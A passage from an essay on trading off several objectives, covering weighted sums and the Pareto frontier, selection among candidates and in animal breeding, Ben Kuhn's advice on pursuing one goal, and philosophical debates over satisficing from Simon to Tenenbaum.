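On Sunday, the weights are better for both objectives than an even split. This is no longer true on Monday, because the agent then knows which kind of week it is in, and the even split is undominated in either kind. An agent that committed to the weights on Sunday can follow them. An agent that first learns of the theorem on Monday has to decide whether to act on its current beliefs or on those it held the day before, and the addendum doesn't resolve this.

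Beliefs complicate the trade-off further when the objectives belong to different people. The abstract of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* cites a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under which an agent can use fixed weights if the people it acts for agree on how likely the outcomes of every policy are. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two people with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, he found that the weights shift by Bayes' rule towards whoever predicts better. If one person thought a drought had an 80 percent chance and the other thought 40 percent, a drought would double the first person's weight relative to the other's. In effect they have made a bet, which both accepted because each expected to win. A couple who disagree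 about whose career will take off could make the same kind of deal.

Wei Dai had another complaint, which seems to me more damaging for anyone who hopes to use the theorem as a guide. An agent that doesn't already know its weights would have to find the frontier, choose a point on it and get the weights from the slope there, and by then it has made the decision. Nisan agreed that the theorem doesn't help people work out their weights. It does give them a reason to compare the rates at which they already trade one objective for another in different parts of their lives, even if they don't know which rate is right.

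### An option that no weights select

The no-dents assumption matters most when the agent has only a few options. Suppose the options are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45). None dominates another, but (45, 45) never has the highest weighted sum. If the weights a and b add up to 1, the options score 100a, 100b and 45. At least one weight is a half or more, so one of the extremes always scores at least 50.

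An agent that moves from (0, 100) to (45, 45) gives up 55 units of y for 45 of x, or 1.22 units of y per unit of x. Going on from there to (100, 0), it gives up 45 units of y for 55 of x, or 0.82 per unit. An agent with fixed weights that accepts the first trade will also accept the second, because it gives up less y for each unit of x, so it never stops in the middle. On the quarter circle, the agent has a reason to stop because it must give up more y for each additional unit of x.

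An agent can still reach the middle option, (45, 45), by requiring at least 40 units of x and then maximising y. Achievement functions, which score an option by its surplus or shortfall against aspiration levels, can also select options that no set of weights would select. So the match between a weight and a minimum requirement holds on the quarter circle but not in general.

If the agent flips a coin between the extremes, it gets (100, 0) on heads and (0, 100) on tails, for an expected (50, 50), which is better than (45, 45) on both objectives. The middle option is now dominated, so nothing is lost when the weights exclude it. This is how drawing lots removes the dents in the theorem. If the agent faces the same choice every week and cares only about its totals, it doesn't need a coin. Alternating between the extremes gives it (100, 100) over two weeks, while taking the middle option twice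 gives it (90, 90).

However, an agent that flips the coin once gets 100 of one thing and none of the other, not the expected 50 of each. A commenter on Nisan's post described someone who needs both food and water to live, and who can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. A coin-flip between the extremes gives an expected 500 units of each, but the person dies after about a day whichever way the coin lands. With 100 units of each, they would have lasted a hundred days.

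Nisan replied that the theorem doesn't apply to this person. Someone with three units of water would rather have three units of food for certain than an even chance of seven or none, so they don't want the highest expected amount of food, even when nothing else is at stake. That seems correct, but it means the theorem applies to considerably fewer cases, because many pairs of objectives are a little like food and water. Few people would toss a coin between a career with no family and a family with no career if they could have a moderate amount of both.

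Changing the scale can allow a weighted sum to select the third option. Suppose the agent values the square root of each amount, so that the first units matter more than later ones. The three options become (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6.7, 6.7). Equal weights now select the third, with a total of 13.4 against 10 for each of the others, and the coin-flip is worth only (5, 5). Because a larger amount has a larger square root, the same options remain undominated, but the new scale changes which of them a weighted sum can select and whether a gamble beats them. An agent that uses weights therefore has to choose its scale as carefully as the weights.

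## How each added objective lowers what the others can reach

The trade-offs so far have mostly been between two objectives. People usually have more than two, and each one they add tends to reduce how much they can achieve of the others.

Suppose an agent wants as much as possible of one objective, f, and then adds a requirement, such as at least 60 units of something else. The requirement may rule out some options, but it can't create any. If A is the set of options before the requirement and B is the set that remains, every option in B is also in A, so

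highest f in B ≤ highest f in A

Adding a requirement leaves the highest f the agent can reach unchanged only if an option that gives the most f already meets the requirement. Otherwise, the requirement lowers the highest f the agent can reach.

In the hours example, requiring 60 units of a second objective takes 36 hours and lowers the agent's main objective from 100 units to 80. Requiring 60 units of a third leaves 28 hours for the main objective and lowers it to 52.9 units. The third objective's requirement causes a loss of about 27 units, compared with 20 for the second's, because under diminishing returns each hour taken from the main objective reduces it more when fewer hours remain. The agent can't meet the same requirement for a fourth objective, because the three requirements would take 108 of its 100 hours.

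The result limits what an agent can reach, so an agent that is well short of its limit may still do better on its existing objectives after adding a new one. For example, someone who takes up running may find that they get more work done. They could have gone running before, so the most work they could do already included the benefit of running.

An agent that adds a new objective to a total, rather than adding a requirement, may also end up with more of one old objective, but only by getting less of another. Say a tenant adds up scores for light and quiet, and prefers a flat that scores 5 for light and 6 for quiet to one that scores 6 and 4. If she starts counting the view as well, on which the flats score 0 and 3, she will switch to the second flat and have more light than before. But her total for light and quiet will fall from 11 to 10. It could not have risen, because she had already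 chosen the flat with the higher total.

The proof does not show how large the loss is. That depends partly on whether the agent divides its own effort among the objectives or chooses among ready-made options.

### Dividing effort among more objectives

If the agent in the hours example divides its 100 hours equally among n objectives, each gets 100/n hours and reaches

10√(100/n) = 100/√n

units. With constant returns each reaches 100/n, and with the increasing returns used earlier each reaches 100/n².

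| Objectives | Square-root returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70.7 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 10 | 1 |

With square-root returns, adding a second objective lowers the first by 29 units. Adding a tenth lowers each of the other nine by less than 2 units, or about 15 units altogether. Busy people may find it easy to take on one more commitment because each existing one suffers so little. But the small losses add up, and an agent with ten objectives achieves less than a third of what it could have achieved on any one of them alone.

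Going from one objective to ten raises the sum of the amounts from 100 to 316 with square-root returns, leaves it at 100 with constant returns, and lowers it to 10 with increasing returns.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

An employer has to choose one of the people who applied. She can't make a candidate better at arithmetic by shifting effort away from the candidate's punctuality. Someone choosing a flat or a job also has to take one of the available options as it is.

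Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each has n traits that are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each trait in standard deviations from the average, so that about one candidate in six is more than 1 above average and about one in forty-four is more than 2 above. The best of 1,000 candidates on a single trait is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer instead picks the candidate with the highest total, she gets less of each trait:

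1. The variances of independent traits add up, so the total of n traits has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n.
2. The highest of 1,000 totals is therefore 3.24√n above the average total, on average.
3. The traits are interchangeable, so each supplies an equal share of this, which is 3.24√n/n = 3.24/√n.

That gives 2.29 standard deviations on each of two traits, 1.87 on each of three and 1.02 on each of ten.

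The loss factor is 1/√n, as in the hours example, but here it comes from the bell curve rather than from diminishing returns to effort. If the employer gives two traits weights of 3 and 4, her choice averages 1.94 on the first and 2.59 on the second. The average results for all possible weights also lie on a quarter circle, here with a radius of 3.24.

A larger pool helps only a little. The employer would need about 250,000 candidates to get 3.24 on each of two traits by choosing the one with the highest total.

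Correlation matters much more. If every pair of traits has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is n + n(n − 1)ρ, and the same steps show that each trait averages

3.24 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

When ρ is 1, all the traits measure the same thing, so the factor stays at 1 however many the employer adds. When ρ is 0.5, the factor is 0.87 for two traits and 0.74 for ten, and it never falls below √0.5, or 0.71. For two traits with a correlation of −0.5, it is 0.5. Many traits cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, because two traits that are both negatively correlated with a third tend to go together. The lowest possible common correlation for n traits is −1/(n − 1). At that correlation, every candidate has the same total, so choosing the highest achieves nothing.

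### Separate cut-offs

The employer might instead set a minimum for each trait and reject anyone who falls below any of them. Whether that makes her a satisficer depends on what she does with those who pass. If a share q of the candidates passes each cut-off, and the traits are independent, a share qⁿ passes all n. To expect one of 1,000 candidates to pass them all, she needs 1,000qⁿ = 1. With one trait, she can insist on the top 0.1 percent. With two, she has to accept the top 3.2 percent on each, with three the top 10 percent, and with ten roughly the top half.

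These cut-offs are optimistic. One candidate passes them on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that nobody does. To be 95 percent sure of finding someone, the employer must relax the cut-offs to the top 5.5 percent on each of two traits, or the top 56 percent on each of ten.

When a candidate does pass on every trait, they are a good choice. A candidate in the top 3.2 percent on both of two traits averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on each, slightly less than the 2.29 from choosing the highest total. The gap is wider with ten traits, where a passing candidate averages 0.80 and the one with the highest total averages 1.02.

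### Dominance rules out fewer and fewer options

An agent that dislikes both totals and cut-offs can still reject dominated options, but this also becomes less useful as objectives are added. With two independent traits, the expected number of undominated candidates is easy to work out. Line the candidates up from best to worst on one trait. The candidate in place k is undominated only if she beats all k − 1 people ahead of her on the other trait, and the chance of that is 1/k. The expected number is therefore

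1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

With three traits, the candidate in place k must be undominated among the first k on the remaining two traits, and the sum comes to about 29. *Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) collects about a dozen equivalent formulas for any number of traits and traces the earliest to a 1966 paper by Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. The table shows these counts alongside the earlier results for 1,000 candidates.

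| Traits | Average on each trait, choosing the highest total | Cut-off on each trait that one candidate should pass | Undominated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | top 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.29 | top 3.2% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.87 | top 10% | 29 |
| 5 | 1.45 | top 25% | 157 |
| 10 | 1.02 | top 50% | 765 |

Dominance removes more than 99 percent of the candidates when there are two traits but less than a quarter when there are ten, so the agent then needs another way to choose among the remaining 765.

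The consultant with five offices and five criteria was in much the same position. Four of his offices were undominated, and random rankings would have left about 4.5 undominated on average.

Conflict between the traits leaves more candidates undominated. Bai and colleagues also consider candidates spread evenly over the region where the traits add up to no more than a fixed total. With two traits and 1,000 candidates, about 55 are undominated instead of 7.5, because a candidate who is strong on one trait can have only a little of the other.

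### The evidence from animal breeding

Livestock breeders choose a few parents from many animals and want several traits at once, such as milk, fertility and healthy udders. NSIF, an American federation for the improvement of pigs, compares a breeder's power of selection to a monthly income, which can buy one or two large items or smaller quantities of more. This comparison slightly overstates the loss, because half the money buys half as much, while a breeder who selects for two unrelated traits can get 71 percent of the possible progress on each.

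In 1942, the geneticists Hazel and Lush compared three ways of breeding for several traits: selecting on a total score, setting a separate cut-off for each trait, and improving one trait for a generation or more before moving on to the next. According to Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, they assumed that the traits were independent and equal in variability, heritability and economic value. Under those assumptions, the total score was the most efficient method and one trait at a time was the least. For n traits, the total score was √n times as efficient as one trait at a time, or 1.41 times for two traits and 1.73 times for three.

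When a breeder selects on a total score, each of the n traits improves in every generation by 1/√n of what it would gain alone. When the breeder takes turns, each trait makes its full gain in only one generation out of n, so it averages 1/n of that gain per generation. The total score therefore improves each trait √n times as fast. In the earlier arithmetic, taking turns corresponds to dividing hours with constant returns, and the total score to dividing them with square-root returns.

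Using a separate cut-off for each trait works better than taking turns between traits, but worse than using a total score. If a breeder keeps one animal in ten and wants two equally important traits, the chosen parents are 1.24 standard deviations above average on each trait under a total score and 1.13 under separate cut-offs, compared with an average of 0.88 if the breeder takes turns. The total score's advantage over cut-offs is about 10 percent, or slightly less if the breeder keeps only one animal in twenty, and it grows with more traits. A breeder who keeps one animal in ten and uses equal cut-offs on eight independent traits can reject only the worst quarter on each.

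Young then dropped the assumption that the traits were equally important, and much of the total score's advantage disappeared. If one trait matters twice as much as the other, selecting on the total score beats selecting on the more important trait alone by 12 percent. If it matters three times as much, the advantage is only 5 percent, and Young thought a breeder might as well ignore the less important trait to save effort.

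However, taking turns works very badly when animals that are good on one trait tend to be poor on an equally important one. Young found the total score twice as efficient as taking turns when the measured correlation between the traits was −0.5, whatever their genetic correlation. The measured correlation doesn't affect progress from selecting on a single trait, but when it is negative, total scores vary less, so a given genetic advantage stands out more clearly in the total. A total score doesn't guarantee progress on every trait, though. Young calculated that selecting Australian sheep on an index combining fleece weight and crimps (the waves in wool) would be expected to reduce the number of crimps in future generations. A breeder who wants to avoid that needs to set a requirement for crimps as well as giving them a weighting in the index.

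Later work has mostly kept Hazel and Lush's ranking but found a smaller gap between total scores and cut-offs. Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, simulated twenty cycles of crop breeding with two traits whose genetic correlation was −0.5. In each cycle, the breeder chose 50 parents from 5,000 plants. The best possible cut-offs gave about the same progress as a total score. The total score had an advantage, of 4 percent, only when the breeder could measure each plant's genetic value almost perfectly.

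Badly chosen cut-offs did worse. Keeping the best tenth of the plants on one trait and then the best tenth of those on the other produced less progress, even when the traits were equally valuable. The second cut sets a lower standard than the first, although both keep a tenth, because plants that survive the first cut tend to be poor on the other trait. To find the right cut-offs, the breeder needs to know how much each trait is worth, which a total score also requires.

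Cut-offs do have the practical advantage that they can let a breeder select before all the traits are mature, as Hazel and Lush themselves noted (cited in Philipsson, Banos and Arnason, 1994, *Present and Future Uses of Selection Index Methodology in Dairy Cattle*). For example, a plant breeder can discard most seedlings for disease before paying to test how well the wheat bakes.

Batista and colleagues also found that selection worsened the conflict between the traits. With nearly perfect measurement, the correlation after twenty cycles was 64 percent more unfavourable under the total score and 29 percent under cut-offs. The formulas above treat ρ as fixed, so they probably understate how much a second objective lowers what an agent can reach on the first when it keeps choosing from the descendants of its earlier choices.

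An agent can also lose by dropping an objective it still cares about. In a simulation by Philipsson and colleagues, leaving fertility and resistance to udder infections out of the score made selection 15 to 25 percent less efficient at reaching a goal that included them. They also compare two Swedish breeds of cattle. Breeders of the Red and White used a total score that included fertility, and fertility held steady or rose slightly while milk production improved considerably. Breeders of the Black and White often set the score aside in order to use foreign bulls, and fertility declined. Both breeds ended up producing about the same amount of milk. But the breeds had different ancestors, and nobody knows how much milk the Red and Whites would have given if their breeders had ignored fertility, so the comparison doesn't show that selecting for fertility left milk production unaffected.

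### Kuhn's advice against seeking two goals with one action

The blogger Ben Kuhn argues that people basically shouldn't try to optimise for several things at once, because seeking two things with one action rules out so many options that it is probably not worth it. Someone who wants a job that is both lucrative and good for society, he says, will end up in something like public interest law, which pays vastly less than finance and does vastly less good than the best charitable work. Similarly, a person who starts a company for altruistic reasons should either make as much money as possible and donate it, or create as much value as possible through the company itself, because the two aims call for different decisions about where to set up and how freely to hand out shares.

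Kuhn is right about the search space. Someone who wants a job in the top 0.1 percent on each of two independent traits needs about a million jobs to choose from. It doesn't follow that they should give up on one of the traits. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, and that pay and social good both follow the bell curve. The table compares the best-paid job with the job that has the highest total, showing average results in standard deviations:

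| Correlation | Best-paid job (pay, good) | Highest total (pay, good) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (3.24, −1.62) | (1.62, 1.62) |
| 0 | (3.24, 0) | (2.29, 2.29) |
| 0.5 | (3.24, 1.62) | (2.81, 2.81) |
| 0.9 | (3.24, 2.92) | (3.16, 3.16) |

If the correlation is 0, a job seeker who wants both gives up 0.95 of pay for 2.29 of good, which most people who care about both would accept. If it is 0.5, the second goal costs only 0.43 of pay. At 0.9 it costs almost no pay, but the best-paid job is then nearly as good for society as the one chosen for both goals. A negative correlation also counts against Kuhn's rule, for the opposite reason. Pursuing the second goal then means giving up a lot of pay, but someone who ignores it takes a job that does much less good than average.

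Kuhn's rule works better when the best options are far ahead of the rest, as his repeated "vastly" implies they are. Suppose an average job provides one unit of pay and one of good, and each standard deviation above average triples the amount. A job 3.24 standard deviations above average on pay and average on good then provides about 35 units of pay and 1 of good, while a job 2.29 above average on both provides only about 12 of each. If the job seeker can trade pay and good one for one, the specialised job is worth about 36 units and the compromise about 25.

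A commenter on Kuhn's post pointed out that his examples depend on such an exchange. A well-paid banker can turn pay into social good by giving money to a good charity. Someone buying a car can't make that kind of trade, because they need one car that is reasonably fast, roomy, cheap and economical, and a lot of speed won't make up for having no room for the children.

Another commenter thought that how much one objective limits the others depends on what other people want. Car makers compete for buyers who mostly care about the same things, so a car that is worse than its rivals in every way doesn't sell. The cars that remain are better in one way mainly because they are worse in another, so their features are likely to be negatively correlated, and a car with an extreme value on one feature gives up a lot on the others. The commenter advised looking for important features that nobody else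 is optimising for. For example, a tenant who wants to live near her sister has fewer flats to choose from, but landlords won't charge her extra for being near her sister.

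## Satisficing and how it differs from similar behaviour

An employer who sets a cut-off for each trait may be either a maximiser or a satisficer. If she ranks the candidates who pass and hires the best, she is a maximiser who has screened her applicants first. If she interviews people one at a time and hires the first who passes every cut-off, she is a satisficer.

### Simon's rule

In the usual theories of choice, an agent picks the option with the highest expected value. To do this, it must know what each option might lead to, how likely each outcome is, and how good each outcome is on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations, so he looked for a rule they could follow.

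He began by simplifying the pay-offs. An outcome has a pay-off of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, and the boundary between them is the agent's aspiration level. Someone selling a house might draw the line at $15,000. The agent then takes two steps:

1. It looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. It looks for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set.

An agent that finds an option whose every possible outcome is satisfactory doesn't need to know any probabilities. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophical essays, gives the example of someone at a racetrack who can bet $10 on either of two horses or not bet at all. If keeping the $10 is good enough, they can decide not to bet without studying the horses. An agent that accepts only such options can be very cautious, though. If losing $10 would be unsatisfactory, it must refuse even a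 $10 bet with a 99 percent chance of winning $1,000.

The rule also means the agent doesn't have to investigate most of its options. A maximiser has to know something about all of them, since any one might be the best, but a satisficer can study one promising option and stop if it passes. Simon compared this to planning a country's war production. Checking that a plan stays within the available workforce and steel is easier than finding the best plan that does, and a minimum pay-off is one more limit to check.

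Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a chess game. He estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. A player who wants a good move, not the best one, picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if one of the replies spoils the plan. Using roughly this approach, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

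Accepting any winning move explains only part of the saving. With 10²⁴ lines over sixteen moves, there are about 32 choices per move. If White considers one move at each of her turns but every possible reply, she still has to check 32⁸ lines, or about a trillion. The rest of the saving comes from knowing chess well enough to recognise a won position early and ignore pointless replies. Simon granted that the method helps only if a good share of won positions are clearly won.

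*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper in defence of maximising, objects that Simon's method takes far more work than it seems to. It counts over 50,000 ways to play White's twentieth move, Black's reply and White's next move in a real chess game, and claims that the player would have to follow each one to the end of the game. But that describes an exhaustive search, which Simon was trying to avoid. His player drops a line as soon as it looks clearly won or clearly bad.

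A more obvious objection is that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers for a house may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. Alternatively, money above a certain price may matter so little to her that counting both offers as 1 is a reasonable approximation.

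### Enough of several things

With several objectives, an option is acceptable only if it meets the aspiration level for each one. The person comparing jobs in Simon's example might insist on a certain salary, a mild climate and reasonably pleasant work. Each requirement is in its own units, so the person never has to decide how much salary a mild winter is worth. If a job could turn out in several ways, every possible outcome has to meet the requirements.

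This was Simon's main reason for proposing the rule. If an agent could measure both its pay-offs and the cost of finding more options in money, it could calculate how long to keep searching. But he held that people generally know neither the search costs nor the weights. He applied the same rule to groups, where an option passes if its pay-off to each member is high enough for that member.

A drawback of doing without weights is that a job that falls just short on climate fails, however high the salary. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) describes how the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85 percent of them. The first house he looked at scored 85 percent, so he bought it. His method let other features make up for a missing one, but only because he gave them all equal weight.

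Under Simon's rule, several options may pass, or only one, or none. In the hours example, many options pass if an agent requires 55 units of each objective. If it requires 80 units of x and 60 of y, only one passes. If it requires 80 of each, none does, because that would take 128 hours.

When several options meet its aspiration levels, Simon's agent takes the first one it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it looks. Buyers determine that order for someone selling a house, but Simon admitted that there was no theory to predict it for a chess player. When no option meets its aspiration levels, the agent can lower them or look for options it hasn't yet considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one alternative promised either a very large profit or ruin, at unknown odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the alternatives he allowed and tried to invent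 safer ones.

He expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. If the employer insists on the top 10 percent on each of two independent traits, she will interview 100 people on average to find one who passes. If she relaxes both cut-offs to the top 20 percent, she will need only 25. Adjusting the levels this way makes it likely that some options will pass, but not many.

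### Four kinds of agent that resemble satisficers

A satisficer is hard to recognise from a single choice, because other agents also stop short of the most they could get. One way to tell them apart is to offer them something better without requiring them to give anything up. In Schmidtz's example, a house seller who thinks $200,000 is enough receives two firm offers at the same moment, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, that are otherwise identical.

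Simon's two steps would let her accept either offer, since both are satisfactory. But Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes a later article in which Simon wrote that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives will choose the best it knows of. An ordinary satisficer therefore takes the $210,000. She is still a satisficer because she stops looking once she has a satisfactory offer, so she would have accepted $200,000 if it had come alone the day before.

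People often confuse satisficing with having moderate wants. Schmidtz points out that moderation concerns how much someone wants, while satisficing concerns how they pursue it. A seller who wants a simple life and has no use for another $10,000 gives up nothing she wants by taking the lower offer. She may pick either offer, or prefer the lower one if she values moderation for itself, and either way she does as well as she can by her own standards. A satisficer, by contrast, can have enormous wants and may, for example, settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty.

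An agent may also want as much as possible but take less because of a competing consideration. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, calls this "motivated submaximization". For example, the seller might accept $200,000 from a family to whom she had promised the house. If the two offers differ only in price, she has no such reason and takes the $210,000. Tucker reserves "satisficing" for someone who would still take the $200,000 because she aims at enough for its own sake, and the lower offer is enough. This definition is much narrower than Simon's, and Tucker also calls such behaviour "radical" satisficing.

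An agent with several objectives that gets less than the maximum of each is not necessarily a satisficer, even in Simon's sense. In the hours example, an agent that chooses (80, 60) gets 80 units of x when it could have had 100, but only because it also wants y. It is therefore a motivated submaximiser with respect to x.

A maximiser whose utility has a cap is harder to tell apart from a satisficer. If its utility rises with the price up to $200,000 and then stays level, it values the two offers equally and may take either, like an agent that follows only Simon's two steps. Below the cap, however, it prefers $180,000 to $170,000, while both prices have a pay-off of 0 under Simon's rule. It also prefers a 99 percent chance of $200,000 to a 90 percent chance, though neither gamble passes Simon's test because each might lead to an unsatisfactory outcome.

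Finally, a maximiser may work under constraints. A seller who wants the highest price she can get within a month takes the $210,000, as an ordinary satisficer does. But if $200,000 had been the only offer in the first week, she would have spent the other three weeks looking for a better one, while the satisficer would have sold at once. When Schmidtz asked people how they would choose a house to buy, most said they would look for the best one within such limits, though they didn't think it irrational to stop at a satisfactory one.

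In the hours example, an ordinary satisficer that stopped at (60, 60) would accept another 20 units of y if it had to give up nothing for them, while a radical one might refuse them.

### Whether it can be rational to refuse

An agent that refuses a free improvement knowingly chooses a dominated option. Most philosophers who have written about satisficing think this is irrational, but Slote disagrees. He imagines an office worker who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack from the refrigerator beside the desk. The worker isn't on a diet, too busy, or worried about spoiling dinner, and would enjoy the snack, but feels fine without it.

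Since a snack is a trivial good, Slote adds the example of a fairy-tale hero who can have any wish granted and asks only for enough money to live comfortably, though he knows he would be better off with more. Slote observes that fairy tales are full of moralising about human folly, yet they don't generally treat such a wish as foolish. The hero might be afraid that great wealth would corrupt him, in which case he is choosing what he thinks best for himself. Slote accepts that people sometimes have such motives but sees no reason to assume that they always do.

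The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replied that a rational choice doesn't always need a reason of that kind. He recalled reading that Arthur Balfour, the British politician, once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take either the left or the right staircase up to a party. The reply is weak because the two staircases were equally good, while the hero's two wishes are not.

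Slote also argued that a moderate person can reject great wealth because it is much more than she needs. This answers Pettit better, but it makes her less clearly a satisficer. As Tucker points out, not needing something is then a consideration against the better option, so Slote's moderate person looks more like a motivated submaximiser.

Slote doesn't go as far when he discusses selling a house. He defends a seller who accepts a good offer at once, even though she could wait a few days for a better one at no cost or risk. But if she has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000, he sees no reason why she shouldn't take the $90,000. Holding out for more money can seem like what he calls "grubbing", while accepting money already offered does not. She can also rarely be certain that she will never need the extra $10,000.

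*We Are Optimizers* makes the same point with an example it calls a perfect sale. Moe has five firm offers for his house, each 20 percent higher than the one before. He knows about all of them, loses nothing by waiting, and cares only about the price. If he takes the fourth offer, his reason for preferring it to the third must be the higher price, since the two offers differ in nothing else. The same reason favours the fifth offer over the fourth, so to be consistent he must take the fifth.

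Moe might say that he also values moderation, or his friendship with the fourth buyer. According to *We Are Optimizers*, this makes the fourth offer at least as good as the fifth overall, so he is maximising after all. Slote had already answered a similar argument, that someone who dies to save others is pursuing his own good because he does what he most prefers. As with Jensen's single-valued objective, a description that can be made to fit almost any choice rules nothing out.

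An example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan shows that behaviour alone can't always reveal whether someone is satisficing. She was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when someone offered her the chance to go to Rome. She thought she would be happier there but was content to stay. *We Are Optimizers* supposes that a day is worth 10 units on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, that she has seven days left, that the journey takes one of them, and that the hassle subtracts 2 units. Either choice is then worth 70 units. If the hassle subtracts only 1 unit, Rome is worth 71, and she is satisficing by staying. Nobody watching her could tell which numbers were right, and she may not have had any such numbers in mind.

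Tucker defends satisficing against the argument about consistency by distinguishing two things a reason can do. It can make a choice acceptable, and it can make the alternatives unacceptable unless something counts in their favour. Most critics of satisficing assume that a reason to choose the better option always does both. Tucker suggests that it may do both only when the other option isn't good enough. Once an agent has enough, the fact that an option is better would make it acceptable to take but wouldn't make it wrong to refuse.

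If that is right, Moe can be consistent. The third offer was too low, so he had to prefer the fourth. The fourth was enough, so he could take the fifth but didn't have to. Schmidtz argues that being satisfactory can't justify taking $200,000 over $210,000, because both offers are satisfactory. But Moe only needs to hold that being satisfactory makes either offer acceptable, not that it favours the lower one.

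A satisficer does not frustrate his own aims if his ultimate aim was to get enough. Tucker compares two people who can each have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one. The one who aims at the most possible defeats her own purpose by taking 9 million, but the one who aims at 9 million or more does not.

The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent must always choose the better option, or is sometimes only permitted to. Tucker shows that radical satisficing is coherent and that its critics have mostly assumed the opposite view instead of arguing for it, but he concludes that nobody has yet given a good argument for either side.

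The answer may depend on what the agent is refusing. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka notes that a principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another, and he finds a fixed threshold for "enough" very attractive when the values are subjective, as happiness is. This fits the snack example well, since the worker is already content, but it fits money badly, especially for an agent with several objectives. Someone with enough money for a comfortable house may still be short of free time, and another $10,000 could buy some.

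### Actions that take time

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum rejects satisficing in the simplest case. He thinks that if a buyer wrote down two offers for a house, one for $150,000 and one for $160,000, it would obviously be irrational for the seller to take the lower one. But he defends satisficing as a rule for pursuing goals over time, and his defence doesn't rely on people's limited ability to calculate.

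His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves singing. At any moment, she would rather sing for one more second than train, and one second makes no difference to whether she will be ready for the race. If she always does what she prefers at that moment, she never trains. Her choices are irrational together, though none is irrational on its own, because they make her miss the marathon, which she wanted more than any amount of singing.

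To avoid this, Mary must sometimes stop singing even when another second would have been better and had no downside she could detect. She can't aim for the most singing that still leaves time to train, because one more second always seems compatible with training. Tenenbaum concludes that she succeeds if she does enough of each, where "enough" has no precise boundary. Similarly, a sensible person who enjoys rich food and wants to stay healthy stops eating at some point, even though one more bite never matters.

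A maximiser could reply that the extra second still involves a small sacrifice. Suppose 100 hours of training would take Mary from no chance of finishing the marathon to near certainty. Each second of training adds, on average, about one in 360,000 to her chance of finishing. She would never notice the difference, but she could in principle compare its value with that of a second of singing. If both activities had diminishing returns, she could stop training when the two values were equal.

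To make that comparison, Mary would need to know how much singing a marathon is worth to her. Tenenbaum denies that having two goals commits anyone to such an exchange rate. An economist could question her about every combination of singing and training until her answers formed a complete ranking, but they might not reflect anything she cared about beforehand. Without a rate, Mary is in the same position as Simon's job seeker, who can't say what a mild winter is worth. She can still limit each goal in light of the other, aiming for enough of each for someone who pursues both.

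## Why several goals lead an agent to settle for enough of each

Mary, who has to stop singing in order to train, ends up with less singing than she could have had. There is a simple argument that anyone with several goals should expect the same:

1. The agent's goals draw on the same scarce resource, such as time or money.
2. Returns diminish. Either each further unit of the resource produces less than the one before, or each further unit of what it produces is worth less to the agent.
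3. The best overall plan therefore spends something on every goal and stops short of the most the agent could have of each.
4. To anyone looking at only one of the goals, the agent seems to have settled for enough of it.

If this is right, an agent that maximises a total across its goals will look roughly as if it is satisficing when each goal is viewed separately. But each step of the argument requires conditions, some of which are stronger than they seem.

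Scarcity seems the safest assumption, since even someone with unlimited money has only 24 hours in a day. The German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen worked out much of the argument in 1854, beginning with the division of time among pleasures. He held that a pleasure weakens the longer it continues, and that people do best to stop each one at the point where it has weakened to the same level as the others.

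Suppose a pensioner's enjoyment of reading starts at 10 units an hour and falls by 1 unit with each hour she reads, while her enjoyment of gardening starts at 6 and falls at the same rate. If she has ten free hours, she does best to read for seven and garden for three, at which point both give her 3 units an hour. If she has sixteen, she can read for ten and garden for six, at which point she wants no more of either. Whether her time is scarce therefore depends on both how much time she has and how much she wants to do.

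### Three ways to value the same purchases

In the hours example, an agent that maximises x + y values every unit equally but still splits its time evenly, because each extra hour spent on either one produces less than the hour before. To isolate the effect of diminishing value, suppose an agent has €100 to spend on two goods whose prices don't depend on how much it buys. Both cost €1 a unit at first, and the price of x later rises to €1.50.

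Suppose the agent maximises a weighted sum, 5x + 4y. At first, a euro spent on x yields 5 units of value and a euro spent on y yields 4, so the agent buys 100 units of x and no y. After the price rise, a euro spent on x yields only 3.3, so the agent switches entirely to y.

Now suppose it maximises √x + √y. If x costs p euros, another euro adds about 1/(2p√x) when spent on x and 1/(2√y) when spent on y. The agent does best where these are equal, which means that y = p²x. Since it spends px + y = 100 in all,

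x = 100/(p + p²)

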